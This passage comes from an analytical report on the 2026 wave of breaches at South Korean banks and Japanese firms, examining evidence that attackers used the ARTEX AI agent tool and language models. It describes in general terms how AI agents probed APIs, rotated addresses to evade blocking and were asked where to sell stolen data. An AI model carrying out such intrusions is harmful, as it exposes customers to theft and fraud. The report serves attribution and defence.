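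CrowdStrike said it could not definitively identify the attacker from the information available. Stanciuc reported on 8 October that nobody had been charged and that the South Korean authorities had not identified anyone.

CrowdStrike also found the same Telegram username in other activity, including research into weaknesses in a Telegram-based marketplace for NFTs (tradeable digital certificates of ownership) and a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. This makes it more likely that the account belonged to somebody who really looked for security holes, and less likely that the user had made it up for the résumé. The evidence still links the activity to a username, not a person. The suspected attack on a Chinese company also fits a hacker working for money somewhat better than one working for the Chinese government.

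CrowdStrike's report also included a phone number. Reuters called it, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. He could have been guilty, someone could have used his number without permission, or the number could have been wrong, among other explanations. Publishing contact details helps other investigators test a lead, but it also exposed the man to calls from journalists, and potentially from angry bank customers, based on a document that CrowdStrike itself did not consider conclusive.

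The wording of the news reports became firmer within a day. Reuters first reported on 8 October that the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old based in Guangdong. The fuller version that Claims Journal published on 9 October said that the suspect "was likely" one, which matches CrowdStrike's use of "likely" about the personal details. Both versions give the age and place in the opening sentence, but neither mentions the contradictory birth date.

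### The judgement and its basis

CrowdStrike's formal judgement was narrower. The company said it had not attributed the activity to any named adversary, but assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker was "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated". It based this on "the use of the Chinese-developed tool ARTEX and observed Chinese-language prompts". The judgement does not cover the attacker's nationality or location, and its stated basis does not include the résumé.

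The use of ARTEX is the weaker of the two stated reasons, although its use in September is somewhat better evidence than its use in November would have been. The English translation appeared only after the campaign, so whoever ran ARTEX against the banks in September probably had to work with a Chinese interface. That is easier for someone who reads Chinese, although a browser can translate a web page well enough for most purposes.

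The prompts are more convincing, though some are stronger evidence than others. Someone else might have written the instructions in the markdown document, because people share prompts for security testing just as they share code. Requests typed during a session are harder to explain away, because a person dealing with an unexpected problem will usually write in a language that comes easily. An attacker could fake this, but doing so in every session would take discipline, and this attacker had left the main server's files open to anyone who looked.

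The evidence for a financial motive comes from other requests in the files. The user asked where people usually sell data from Korean breaches and wanted help finding Korean Telegram groups that trade in it. Yonhap said these questions suggested a possible financial motive, but BleepingComputer pointed out that the records showed no specific plan for making money from the stolen data. A professional criminal would normally know where to sell a bank's customer list before stealing it.

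The résumé points to another possible motive, since someone who wants to present the intrusions as professional achievements may be looking for work or recognition. This is compatible with the financial explanation, because a job also brings in money and a young hacker could easily want both. But it suggests an opportunist who tried a new tool, found that it worked and only then considered what to do with the results. "Financially motivated" is a reasonable label for such a person, as long as readers don't take it to mean an established criminal business.

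None of this evidence points to a state. CrowdStrike did not link the campaign to any known hacking group, and a state operator would have had little reason to ask an AI agent where to sell bank data. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking. A government would probably say this whether or not it was involved, so the statement is not evidence either way.

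### What an outsider could check

Some of this account can be tested without relying on CrowdStrike. The banks disclosed the breaches and the numbers of customers affected. Companies that scan the internet keep records of what a given address displayed on a given day, so an analyst who has the addresses could look for signs that an ARTEX console was online during the campaign. The South Korean authorities were better placed to test the account because they had their own list of addresses and access to the banks. They could check whether CrowdStrike's two servers appeared in the logs at the right times.

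The contents of the open directories are harder to verify. Unless someone else saved copies while the directories were open, outsiders can examine only the passages CrowdStrike published, and context from the rest of the sessions might change the meaning of a quoted request. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, xAI and the reseller could confirm from their records which models the attacker used, but those records are also private.

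The same files could help investigators establish whether this attacker was active elsewhere. If ARTEX turned up on a server used against companies in another country, they would want to know whether that server had ever communicated with the Hong Kong address, whether it held the same Chinese testing instructions word for word, and whether its operator bought access to DeepSeek through the same reseller account. A matching account would be the strongest evidence of the three, because strangers can copy instructions and a reseller can have many customers.

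## Japan's breaches of September and October and the first signs of AI

Japanese companies had been announcing breaches for weeks when CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean banks. ITmedia's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) named three on 8 October: the car-sharing service Times Car Share, the barbecue chain Yakiniku King and a subsidiary of GMO Internet Group, which is also the parent of GMO Ierae. A day later The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026), a Reuters report, added the brokerage Daiwa Securities, the mobile operator SoftBank and the convenience-store chain Lawson, but gave no dates, figures or causes for these three. 井上 (2026), in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*, also mentions an attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays.

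| Organisation | What the press reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Times Car Share | Images of driving licences leaked | ITmedia |
| Yakiniku King | More than 10 million records leaked | ITmedia |
| Subsidiary of GMO Internet Group | Fraudsters turned loyalty points into cash | ITmedia |
| Daiwa Securities, SoftBank, Lawson | Unspecified "cyberincidents" | The Straits Times |
| IDC Frontier | Ransomware attack on 7 October; about 500 organisations affected, including local governments | 井上 |

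*JPCERT/CC、国内で相次ぐ個人情報漏えいに注意喚起* (三村, 2026) lists two more large breaches, at the discount retailer MrMax and the paid-survey site infoQ. A GMO company runs infoQ, so the infoQ breach is probably the case in the table's third row.

GMO Ierae said on 19 October that eight of the companies it had found among the attackers' targets had disclosed leaks in September or October, but it did not name them. Some of the breaches in the table may therefore be unrelated to ARTEX.

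### The size of the wave

In *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について*, an analysis for the security company Macnica, 瀬治山 (2026) counted 119 disclosed leaks of personal data through Japanese web systems between January and 6 October 2026, compared with 84 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. Of the 119, 81 were disclosed in July or later, an average of about 25 a month, up from about six a month in the first half of the year.

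The breached systems included a library catalogue, a seat-reservation system for a sightseeing train and a booking site for a university seminar house, none of which is a usual target. In 11 of the 81 recent cases, only details such as names and contact information leaked, which are hard to misuse on their own. 瀬治山 concluded that the attackers were probably trying any public site that held personal data, then looking for other sites built with the same technology.

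瀬治山's list of 81 cases includes only leaks that resembled the current wave. It leaves out ransomware, attacks with passwords stolen from other services, and a phishing campaign against hotels. The cases are alike partly because 瀬治山 selected them that way, so the list can't show that one attacker was behind them. Reuters cited TrendAI figures that also rose, to 86 incidents in September, about 18 per cent more than in August and 37 per cent more than in July.

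Disclosures can rise without an equal rise in attacks, as Toshio Nawa told 田渕 (2026), whose *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* collects interviews with security specialists from 6 to 9 October. Some notices concerned older breaches that investigators had only just uncovered, and others updated earlier announcements. A breach at one contractor can also lead several clients to publish notices. *週刊CSIRTブリーフィング* (三村, 2026) reports breaches that spread this way from two suppliers, Commune and SpeeCAN RAIDEN. 瀬治山 counted each contractor's breach once, which removes the duplicates but not the late discoveries.

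The intruders also overloaded systems and set off notifications to customers, which 瀬治山 suggests helped victims notice them. Thieves in 2025 who did neither might have gone undetected and so been left out of the statistics.

### How the intruders got in

In 65 of the 81 recent cases, companies disclosed too little for 瀬治山 to classify how the intruders got in. Nine organisations blamed a flaw in a shared product such as a plug-in or an analysis tool, four blamed stolen or guessed passwords, and three blamed their own site's settings or access controls.

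In investigators' logs, however, 瀬治山 saw attackers searching individual sites for mistakes specific to each one, especially in their APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Companies may under-report such mistakes in their notices because a mistake in their own code is harder to explain and more embarrassing than a flaw in a well-known product, which has a public reference number they can cite.

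On 8 October, JPCERT/CC, the non-profit that coordinates responses to security incidents in Japan, issued an alert titled *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026). It warned that its information was limited and fragmentary, and that the methods it listed did not apply to every case. Some attackers scanned each target for many known flaws and for carelessly exposed files, such as backups. Others exploited a flaw in Metabase, a program for analysing company data, which JPCERT/CC had already warned about in August. Still others went through the APIs behind smartphone apps.

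Suppose the kitchenware shop from the earlier example has an app. Anyone can download the app and take it apart, and its code may contain the address of the shop's API and a secret key that a programmer left there. An intruder can use these to send requests that no button in the app would produce, such as one that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. The server will carry out the request if it checks only the key. JPCERT/CC had received reports of attackers changing users' privileges, creating accounts and sending malformed login tokens to see how the server's response changed.

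Other organisations described similar weak points. IPA, a government-backed technology agency, issued its own warning, and TechTargetジャパン's *金融・通信で情報漏えいが続出* (2026) reported leaks in finance and telecommunications through internal tools and APIs. According to 三村's *国内Web・アプリの情報漏えい公表119件、約7割が7月以降* (2026), the security firm LAC said on 15 October that server intrusions made up 52 per cent of its emergency call-outs.

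None of these methods requires AI. 瀬治山 had seen no sign that attackers were using AI to discover unknown flaws in widely used software. Hiroshi Kawaguchi told 田渕 that the weaknesses had been there for months or years. Motoki Nishio said that login details for almost all the victims had gone on sale shortly before the breaches. If he is right, stolen passwords explain far more than the four cases in 瀬治山's classification, and could account for many of the 65 unexplained cases. Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, argued in INTERNET Watch's *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026) that AI is not a major threat to organisations that deal properly with their vulnerabilities. That may be sound advice for a single company, but it does not explain why so many old weaknesses led to leaks within a few months.

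### What an AI agent looks like in a log

The most detailed public example comes from the web-security firm Cyber Security Cloud. 西川 (2026), in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*, searched the firm's traffic records from 18 September to 8 October, starting from two suspicious addresses that Macnica had published. An attacker had used 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, and several attacks involved more than 1,200 requests in that time. 西川 attributed the requests to one attacker because they shared an identifier.

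In one attack, the intruder first tried SQL injection on the login page, entering database commands in the form in the hope that the site would run them. When that failed, the intruder logged in with an account apparently created beforehand and tried injection again on the pages behind the login. That failed too, so the intruder looked for a way to steal other members' loyalty points. The intruder left after trying everything once, and 西川 found no sign of a return on another day.

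西川 thought the traffic was too heavy for manual work. But it lacked the sudden floods and fixed patterns that attack tools usually produce, and the method changed after each failure, as if something were reading the site's responses. 西川 therefore suggested that an AI agent or something close to one was responsible, but said this was an inference from behaviour and that no direct trace of AI had been found.

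An ordinary scanner would send two victims, the kitchenware shop and the bookshop, much the same requests in much the same order. If an agent got an odd error from the kitchenware shop's order page, its next ten requests there might all concern that error, while its requests to the bookshop followed a different course. An agent's log can therefore show the sustained activity of a machine along with changes of direction that normally indicate a person.

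However, a person with scripts could produce the same log. The attack averaged about one request every two seconds, which is easy for a script, and fewer than four requests per address. Attackers can rent large pools of addresses, and a few lines of code will switch between them and vary the pauses. The free tool sqlmap, which 西川 saw in use against some sites, adjusts its injection attempts to a site's responses. A skilled intruder could also let scripts send most of the requests and step in whenever the scripts got stuck, which over 40 minutes would look very much like an agent.

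This alternative becomes less plausible as the number of sites grows. One specialist could work through a single shop in an afternoon, but tailoring the attack to dozens of differently built sites would take a team or a lot of time. 西川 saw the methods vary greatly between sites, from sqlmap to software imitating a smartphone app. This argument only works if the same attacker was behind all the logs, and the evidence for that was weaker. 西川 relied on no address seeming to attack several sites at once, but separate attackers, each with their own pool of addresses, could produce the same pattern.

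Other specialists inferred the use of AI from what attackers could be expected to do. Kazuhiro Nakanishi of Akamai told ITmedia that many of the attacks seemed to chain together individually minor weaknesses. AI does this much faster than people, so he found it unnatural to suppose that attackers were not using it, though he added that an outsider can't be certain about any single incident. 井上 reported that 瀬治山 and two co-authors from other firms had no log or trace that proved the use of AI, but thought it unrealistic for people to probe so many sites so broadly by hand.

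These arguments make it very likely that the attackers used AI in some way, but they establish little about how. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that one could assume all attackers were using AI in some capacity. If so, the interesting question is whether the attackers asked a chatbot to improve a script or had an agent run the whole intrusion, which is hard to tell from a victim's logs.

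### GMO Ierae's first post

GMO Ierae published its own analysis on 14 October, according to the post's URL, or 15 October, according to 梅林. The company worked from forensic logs, so its conclusion was also an inference.

The post described attackers who switched among hundreds of addresses to get around equipment that blocks suspicious ones. As with 西川's example, this shows automation but not necessarily AI.

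It also described the use of AI to find flaws in software versions that vulnerability notices do not list. These notices normally list the affected versions, but the list may be incomplete, for instance because nobody tested the older ones. A company running an unlisted version will tend to assume that it is safe, and a simple scanner that compares version numbers will miss it. An attacker who succeeds against such a version has probably studied it or adapted an existing attack. That is better evidence of AI than a change of address, because the work is tedious and a language model can do a lot of it quickly. But human researchers do the same work, and server logs record the requests without showing who or what devised them.

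Daiki Fukumori, who heads GMO's cybercrime centre, also drew on research into distinguishing human attacks from AI attacks in logs. He judged it "almost certain" that the attackers had used AI. The reliability of that judgement depends partly on how often the method mistakes a scripted human attack for an AI one. In a follow-up post on 19 October, he described his earlier conclusion a little more cautiously, as an estimate that AI attacks were highly likely.

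Fukumori thought that skilled attackers had thoroughly analysed the mismatch between what attackers do and what defenders expect, and were using AI to exploit it. He did not think that AI had simply made hacking easy for everyone. The unlisted versions fit his explanation well, since the defender trusts the list and the attacker has chosen to test it.

### The first look at attack servers

On 15 October, JPCERT/CC's *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026) reported on servers that attackers had apparently used, which provided better evidence than the logs. JPCERT/CC said it had confirmed that AI was used to scan for known flaws and to attack through APIs.

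One server held an app intended for users outside Japan and a script that the attacker had probably used to test for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address they choose. Another held several Android apps and files related to Blutter and jadx, two programs for reverse-engineering apps. These files are consistent with the route through smartphone apps that JPCERT/CC had described a week earlier. A human attacker might keep the same files, and the post's text does not explain which traces revealed the AI. Even so, JPCERT/CC described AI use as confirmed, while 西川 and GMO Ierae had called it likely, and unlike them it was not selling security products.

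JPCERT/CC also examined a server that had no direct connection to the wave but contained signs of attempts to evade security software and break into internal networks.

The published findings overlap more than they first appear to, because both addresses from which 西川 started are also in JPCERT/CC's alert and its post of 15 October. The investigators were therefore looking at some of the same machines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be.

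### Whether anyone had mentioned South Korea

JPCERT/CC wrote that the servers had also attacked services aimed at regions outside Japan, but it did not name the regions. Its post mentions neither South Korea nor ARTEX. The Reuters report of 9 October described the two countries' breaches together, as examples of AI making hacking easier for criminals, but did not suggest a common attacker. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, told Reuters that Japan was undergoing "carpet bombing" and that AI had largely removed the language barrier that once hindered foreign hackers. If he is right about the language barrier, the attackers could have been from almost anywhere.

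ITmedia's article of 8 October named GLM-5.3, one of the models CrowdStrike had just linked to the Korean attacker, but only as an example of a model with strong hacking abilities. The article offered no evidence that anyone had used GLM-5.3 in Japan.

The descriptions of the attackers did not match well either. Fukumori described experts who had studied their opponents closely. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Reuters that the Korean attacker's capabilities were "not terribly sophisticated", and the company thought that person probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI. The difference is weak evidence against a single attacker, because an AI agent can make a mediocre hacker's work look expert. GMO Ierae linked the Japanese and South Korean attacks on 19 October, after it found ARTEX on a server behind the Japanese ones.

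## The 19 October report: what was found on the attack servers

GMO Ierae announced its discovery in a post about a page long, which Daiki Fukumori wrote as a follow-up to his analysis of victims' logs a few days earlier. His team had since examined infrastructure behind attacks on Japanese companies and confirmed that somebody was using ARTEX there. Fukumori took this as support for his earlier estimate that the attackers were using AI.

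Fukumori did not explain how his team found the infrastructure. It must have been difficult, because his earlier post described attackers who switched among hundreds of addresses, so a victim's logs would mostly show relays, not the server running the attack. The attacker may have connected directly once by mistake, or an organisation with a wider view of internet traffic may have traced the server. The team could also have searched the internet for ARTEX consoles and picked out one with Japanese targets. A server traced from a breached company's logs is already linked to a breach, but investigators would still have to establish that link for a server found by searching for consoles. Fukumori wrote that the team had been looking into the source of the attack in an intrusion case, which suggests that the team started from a breach.

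### Seven servers and their targets

In Japanese, Fukumori's term "attack-source infrastructure" could mean one machine or several. 三村 (2026), in *GMOサイバーセキュリティ、国内企業へのサイバー攻撃攻撃で中国製AIペネトレーションツール「ARTEX」使用を確認*, a report for a Japanese security news site, takes it to mean a single machine. This is probably right, because Fukumori then describes six further machines.

The ARTEX server had targeted about 20 Japanese companies. Nine of them ran websites in the same line of business, which Fukumori did not name. His team, helped by outside organisations, found that the server had attacked almost nobody outside Japan, though he limited this claim to what the firm could observe. If the team had read the server's own records, this limit may not matter much. But if it knew the targets mainly from Japanese companies' logs, it would have missed most foreign victims, and the server would have seemed to focus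 on Japan even if it did not. "Almost" implies that the team saw at least one target elsewhere, but Fukumori did not say where.

The team then looked for similar set-ups and found six more servers that used AI and attacked mainly Japanese companies. Fukumori listed the main industries that each one targeted:

| Server | Main industries |
|---|---|
| 1 | Digital gifts, retail |
| 2 | Education, gifts, printing |
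| 3 | Gift points, marketing |
| 4 | Insurance, finance |
| 5 | E-commerce, media, logistics |
| 6 | E-commerce |

Gifts or gift points appear on three of the six lists. A thief can spend or resell a gift code within minutes, without finding a buyer for stolen personal data. The intruder whom 西川 followed through Cyber Security Cloud's records was also looking for loyalty points to steal. The lists therefore suggest the attackers wanted money, although schools and printing companies fit that explanation less well. Fukumori did not discuss motive.

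He confirmed ARTEX on only one of the seven servers and called the other six "AI-using". ARTEX was the main news in the post, so he would probably have mentioned it if he had found it on the others. Either those servers ran different software or the team couldn't see what they ran. He also did not explain how he knew they used AI. Saved prompts or language model settings would be strong evidence, but if the team judged by the pattern of requests, its conclusion about these six is the same kind of inference as the one from the logs.

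Attackers were using other AI set-ups against Japan. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) appeared four days later and covered three sets of attack infrastructure aimed at the country. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that one operation investigated by Trend Micro's TrendAI division used 44 AI agents working together. TrendAI found that attackers had tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. A server that used AI and had Japanese targets could therefore have belonged to any of several operations.

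### Observed, inferred and asserted

Fukumori's verbs show fairly well how sure he was of each point. In the table below, "observed" means he reported his team's own findings, "inferred" means he presented a conclusion as an interpretation, and "asserted" means he stated a conclusion as fact although the evidence in the post does not establish it.

| Claim | Fukumori's wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
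| Somebody used ARTEX on infrastructure behind attacks on Japanese companies | "Confirmed" | Observed |
| This supports his earlier reading of the logs | "Backs up" | Inferred |
| Attacks on Japanese companies use the same method as those on the Korean banks | "One may surmise" | Inferred |
| The ARTEX server attacked almost only Japan | "Found", within what the firm could observe | Observed |
| It targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine in one line of business | Plain statement | Observed |
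| The campaigns focus on one country and industry, with a separate server for each | "One can see" | Inferred |
| Six more servers used AI against mainly Japanese companies | "Discovered" | Observed, but he did not explain how he recognised the AI |
| Eight of the targeted companies had announced leaks | Plain statement | Observed |
| One group caused several of the breaches | "Shows" | Asserted |
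| AI was the source of many of the recent intrusions (headline) | "Confirmed" | Asserted |

The comparison with South Korea is one of the more cautious claims. Fukumori wrote that one may surmise that Japanese companies, too, are under attack by the same method. As is normal in Japanese, his sentence has no grammatical subject, so it does not specify whether the same people are responsible. The only common element he identified was ARTEX. CrowdStrike had described two of the services through which the attacker got in during the South Korean attacks, but Fukumori described no entry point in Japan, so readers can't compare the break-ins step by step.

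He was more confident about how the attackers organised their work. He wrote that, from his findings and CrowdStrike's together, one can see campaigns limited to one country and industry, with a separate attack server prepared for each. This sentence has no subject either, and the ITmedia reporter 梅林 added "the attacker" in brackets when quoting it. But the inference holds only if one attacker, or one organised group, was behind both campaigns. If two unrelated attackers had targeted South Korea and Japan, they would have used different servers anyway, and the separation would not be evidence of planning.

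The evidence that the attackers chose their targets by industry is also fairly thin. Only nine of about 20 companies were in the same line of business, and those nine may also have had something else in common, such as a supplier or the software behind their websites. 瀬治山 had already suggested that attackers who got into one site went looking for others built with the same technology. Companies in the same industry often buy the same systems, so this approach would produce a cluster in one industry even if the attackers had no interest in that industry. The industry lists for the six other servers are better evidence of sorting by industry, but Fukumori gave only each server's main industries and did not say how many companies were on each list.

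### From target to victim

Fukumori's strongest claim is that one attack group's crimes caused several of the breaches. His evidence is that his team had confirmed the eight companies as targets, and each had announced a leak in September or October.

Suppose the bookshop from the earlier example is on the list of other shops that the investigator found on the attack server, and a month later it announces that its customer data was stolen. The intruder who made the list may have taken the data. Or that intruder may have failed, and someone else may have logged in with a stolen password. The data could also have leaked from a contractor that sends out the bookshop's newsletters. The bookshop was a target and announced a leak in all three cases, but the data left through the attack server only in the first.

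Investigators could settle the matter by finding the bookshop's customer records on the server, or by matching a successful step in the attacker's records with an entry in the bookshop's own logs. ARTEX's records make this easier than it is with most tools. Fukumori's team may have had such evidence, especially if it was working for some of the victims, but he reported only that the eight companies were targets and had disclosed leaks.

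The overlap still makes it likely that at least some of the eight companies lost data to the people who ran these servers. Many thousands of Japanese companies keep customer data online, and 瀬治山 had counted only 119 leaks through web systems between January and early October. If the attackers' choice of targets had nothing to do with the leaks, eight matches would be very unlikely.

There are other explanations for part of the overlap, though. If the team traced the ARTEX server from a breached company, that company may be one of the eight, and its match was guaranteed. Poorly protected sites also attract several intruders. If Motoki Nishio was right that the victims' login details were on sale, many other people could have logged in. Timing could rule out some of the eight, but Fukumori gave no dates for the servers. Companies often announce a leak long after it happened, and a breach from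 early summer can't have come from a server that went online in September.

Even if all eight companies lost their data through these servers, the servers may have belonged to different groups. Fukumori links them because they all used AI, focused on Japan and specialised by industry. He found the six by searching on the theory that the attackers set up a separate server for each campaign. His success somewhat supports that theory, but a search for AI-using servers with Japanese targets would find such servers whoever ran them. A shared password, a common payment account or the same unusual file on several machines would be much better evidence that one group ran them. His team may have found such evidence, but he did not mention any.

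The total number of targets is also unknown. Fukumori reported about 20 for the ARTEX server but gave no number for the other six servers, so nobody outside the investigation can work out how often the attackers succeeded. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) notes that he did not tie any of the leaks to a particular server. It is therefore possible that none of the eight companies was among the ARTEX server's targets.

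Fukumori's claim about one group covers only the breaches in Japan, although his remarks about separate servers for each campaign suggest that the same group may also have attacked the South Korean banks.

### The headline

According to the post's headline, the firm had confirmed that AI was the source of many of the recent intrusions. The evidence in the post covers seven servers and eight companies with disclosed leaks. TrendAI counted 86 incidents in September, so eight companies would be less than a tenth of one month's total, though the two firms may have counted differently. The headline could still be true, because attackers may have used the six other servers against hundreds of companies, many of which had not yet noticed or announced anything. But Fukumori did not publish figures that would show this.

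Calling AI the "source" also leaves out the people who must have set up the servers and given the agents their objectives. Fukumori himself had argued in his earlier post that skilled attackers were behind the wave. Masakatsu Morii gave a more balanced account two weeks later, telling INTERNET Watch that the leaks were not due only to AI finding weaknesses or to a rise in AI attacks.

### What GMO Ierae withheld

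Fukumori's text contains no company names, network addresses or file fingerprints. It does not identify the outside organisations, the location of the servers or the language models the attackers used. It names no operator and does not estimate how much data the attackers took.

There are good reasons not to name the companies. At most eight of the roughly 20 companies on the ARTEX server's list had announced leaks, so at least a dozen had not. Some of these had probably blocked the attack, and naming them would have alarmed their customers needlessly. Others may not have known they had lost data. Any that were GMO Ierae's clients would have expected confidentiality. Even naming the line of business the nine shared could have helped other hackers find targets.

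The missing addresses are a greater loss to other defenders. 西川 had reconstructed an attack from the addresses Macnica published, but nobody could do the same with Fukumori's post. A company that feared it was on one of the lists had nothing to search for in its logs, and a rival firm couldn't check whether the server ran ARTEX.

Fukumori wrote that the firm had shared its information with law enforcement to prevent further damage, which is probably the main reason it didn't publish the servers' addresses. The police can demand a customer's name and payment details from the company that rents out a server, which a private firm normally can't do. Publishing the address would have given the operator a reason to wipe the machine first. But the post itself was already a warning. Someone who ran ARTEX against 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in one trade, would recognise the description without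 seeing an address, and whoever ran the other six would recognise the list of industries. Keeping the addresses secret may have given the police some extra time, but probably not much.

Commercial interest may also explain why the addresses were not published. A security firm can use unpublished addresses to protect its own customers, which gives other companies a reason to become customers. The addresses may also have belonged to innocent people whose machines the attackers had hijacked. File fingerprints of ARTEX would have been of little use because so many copies were in circulation.

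Fukumori mentioned the outside organisations only in connection with the analysis of targets, after reporting the discovery of ARTEX, and did not describe their work in detail. They might have been public bodies, internet providers or other security firms, and they may have asked for anonymity. Without their names, a reader can't tell whether they confirmed the findings independently or supplied some of the data behind them.

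The report's lack of a named operator is more informative because GMO Ierae had pointed to a hacking group in a different case only two weeks earlier. GMO Ierae's *日本の研究者を狙うサイバー攻撃 APT23関与の痕跡、学問への越境圧力に懸念* (2026) describes attacks on Japanese academics who study China's domestic affairs. In June 2025, someone posing as a reporter for a real foreign news outlet asked a professor for an interview. A link in the correspondence led to an imitation cloud service that stole a credential for the professor's online accounts. The firm reported traces suggesting that APT23, a group with alleged ties to the Chinese government, was involved.

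In that case, the link was already associated with APT23, so the investigators had a history to compare it with. The use of ARTEX alone did not identify the attacker. GMO Ierae was evidently willing to name a suspected Chinese group when it thought it had the evidence, so in the ARTEX case it had probably found nothing comparable or was leaving the identification to the police.

### How the coverage added certainty

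The text of Fukumori's post does not contain the word "China". Most of the coverage uses it because CrowdStrike had described ARTEX as a tool developed in China, which 三村 shortened to "Chinese-made". The European press often called the tool an AI. Neto's (2026) Portuguese article is headlined *Hackers estão a usar IA chinesa para atacar empresas do Japão* ("Hackers are using Chinese AI to attack companies in Japan"), and Ziegler's (2026) German article is headlined *Japanische Sicherheitsfirma findet Hinweise auf chinesische KI hinter den jüngsten Cyberangriffen* ("Japanese security firm finds signs of Chinese AI behind the latest cyberattacks").

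The phrase "Chinese AI" is misleading because ARTEX has no language model of its own, and the models used in the Japanese attacks may or may not have been Chinese. The phrase could also suggest that the attackers were Chinese, which Fukumori did not claim.

*Un IA chinoise a piraté des millions de données au Japon* (2026), from the Swiss outlet Blick, makes the strongest claim in its headline, that a Chinese AI hacked millions of pieces of data in Japan. The article below it, from the news agency AFP, is much more careful. AFP wrote that dozens of Japanese companies had reported incidents that might affect millions of customers, and that Fukumori had not said where the servers were or who was likely to be running them. The headline attributes the losses from the whole wave of incidents to one tool, although Fukumori had not linked any quantity of data to ARTEX. AFP also quoted him as saying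 that the attacks targeted Japan almost exclusively, but an ellipsis in the quotation apparently replaced his reservation about what the firm could observe.

Several reports blurred the distinction between the ARTEX server and the other six. On 20 October, the Thai news agency InfoQuest described the six servers first and then reported that the attacks had used ARTEX, so a reader would assume that all six ran it. InfoQuest also placed the eight companies in retail, logistics and finance. Those industries come from Fukumori's list of what the servers targeted, and he did not say which industries the eight belonged to. InfoQuest opened its report by saying that a "China-linked" AI tool may have been used, which adds doubt to the one finding that Fukumori had called confirmed. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) refers to "related attack servers",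 but Fukumori had inferred that they were related.

Smaller changes made the findings sound bigger or more official. The Diário de Notícias headline, *Japão deteta utilização de ferramenta chinesa de inteligência artificial em ciberataques*, credits the discovery to Japan, though a private company made it. The Portuguese newspaper also described nine of about 20 companies as half, and reported that ARTEX was used in attacks on all 20. Fukumori had written only that the server where he found ARTEX had been used to target them. An attacker may run several tools from one machine, so some of the 20 may not have been attacked with ARTEX. The newspaper correctly presented the use of the same methods in Japan and South Korea as a suspicion.

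EconoTimes was the most careful of the English-language reports. It called the six servers "AI-using", kept Fukumori's reservation about what the firm could see, and noted that nobody had established that the same operator was active in both countries. Its main error was saying that the investigation with outside organisations had confirmed the use of ARTEX, which AFP's article also implies. Fukumori credited those organisations only with help on the later work, so both reports make it sound as if several organisations had confirmed the central finding.

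### Whether other countries were attacked

Fukumori wrote that his firm was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted countries other than Japan and South Korea. He promised to report on the blog if it learned more, but gave no date. No follow-up on this question is known.

JPCERT/CC had reported on 15 October that servers it was investigating had been used to attack services aimed at regions outside Japan. Neither JPCERT/CC nor GMO Ierae has published enough to show whether any of those servers were among GMO Ierae's seven. If the ARTEX server was one of them, that server's focus on Japan may partly reflect what GMO Ierae could see.

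## How governments responded, and the attack on GMO Internet

The South Korean and Japanese governments were already responding to the breaches when GMO Ierae published its report on 19 October. South Korea's measures concerned the banks. Japan first appealed for stronger passwords and prompt software updates, but the debate turned to surveillance and counter-hacking after an intrusion at GMO Internet, GMO Ierae's sister company, came to light on 21 October.

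### Seoul's response to the bank breaches

President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs of AI use in some of the incidents and called for stronger cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times. He spoke a day before CrowdStrike published its findings. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, issued a consumer alert the same day. Fraud was the main danger to customers, because someone who knows a customer's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as the bank's loan department. Karen Wu of the rating agency Fitch wrote that the breaches had not yet caused material financial losses, but that criminals could use the stolen data in phishing emails and text messages.

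The police, who also opened their inquiry on 6 October, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about CrowdStrike's report.

The FSC told industry associations, regulators and executives at the affected institutions to complete a 12-point self-assessment of their security, The Straits Times reported on 9 October. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, had admitted to parliament a day earlier that the government's early response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

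A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks to a hearing on 19 October, which was by coincidence the day GMO Ierae published its report in Tokyo. They included the heads of Woori and NH NongHyup, which had not confirmed any leak. Lee Hyo-jin reported that Park Sang-hyuk, a ruling-party member of the committee, wanted the banks to make specific promises to spend more on security.

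### Whether to relax network separation

The FSC chairman also told parliament that the government was considering easing network separation, the rule that keeps banks' internal systems off the internet. The financial authorities had already been discussing this since June, and the breaches made it more urgent.

The chairman argued that banks must use AI against attackers who use it. Many of the best AI models run only on their developers' computers, so bank staff can't use them from a machine without an internet connection. The authorities want banks to be able to use outside AI and security services to find weaknesses faster. An attacker with ARTEX can test a bank's public services all night, and may find a hole weeks before a bank that checks its own systems by hand or with older software.

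The case against is that every connection to an outside service is a possible way in for attackers, which the rule is meant to prevent. The service's provider may also suffer a breach. A bank that asks an outside model to look for weaknesses may have to send it program code, network plans or records of earlier faults, all valuable to a thief. An AI agent with access to internal systems could also do damage by accident, as the ARTEX agent that broke into WorkOS did.

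The bank breaches offer only limited support for easing the rule. If Hwang Suk-jin is right that the attackers came in through the banks' supporting networks, separation may have helped keep them out of the core systems. 24matins' *GMO Internet appelle ses clients à la prudence après une intrusion* (2026), a French news article, adds that the attacks CrowdStrike described relied on weak protection, notably missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). Banks can turn on multi-factor authentication without an outside AI model.

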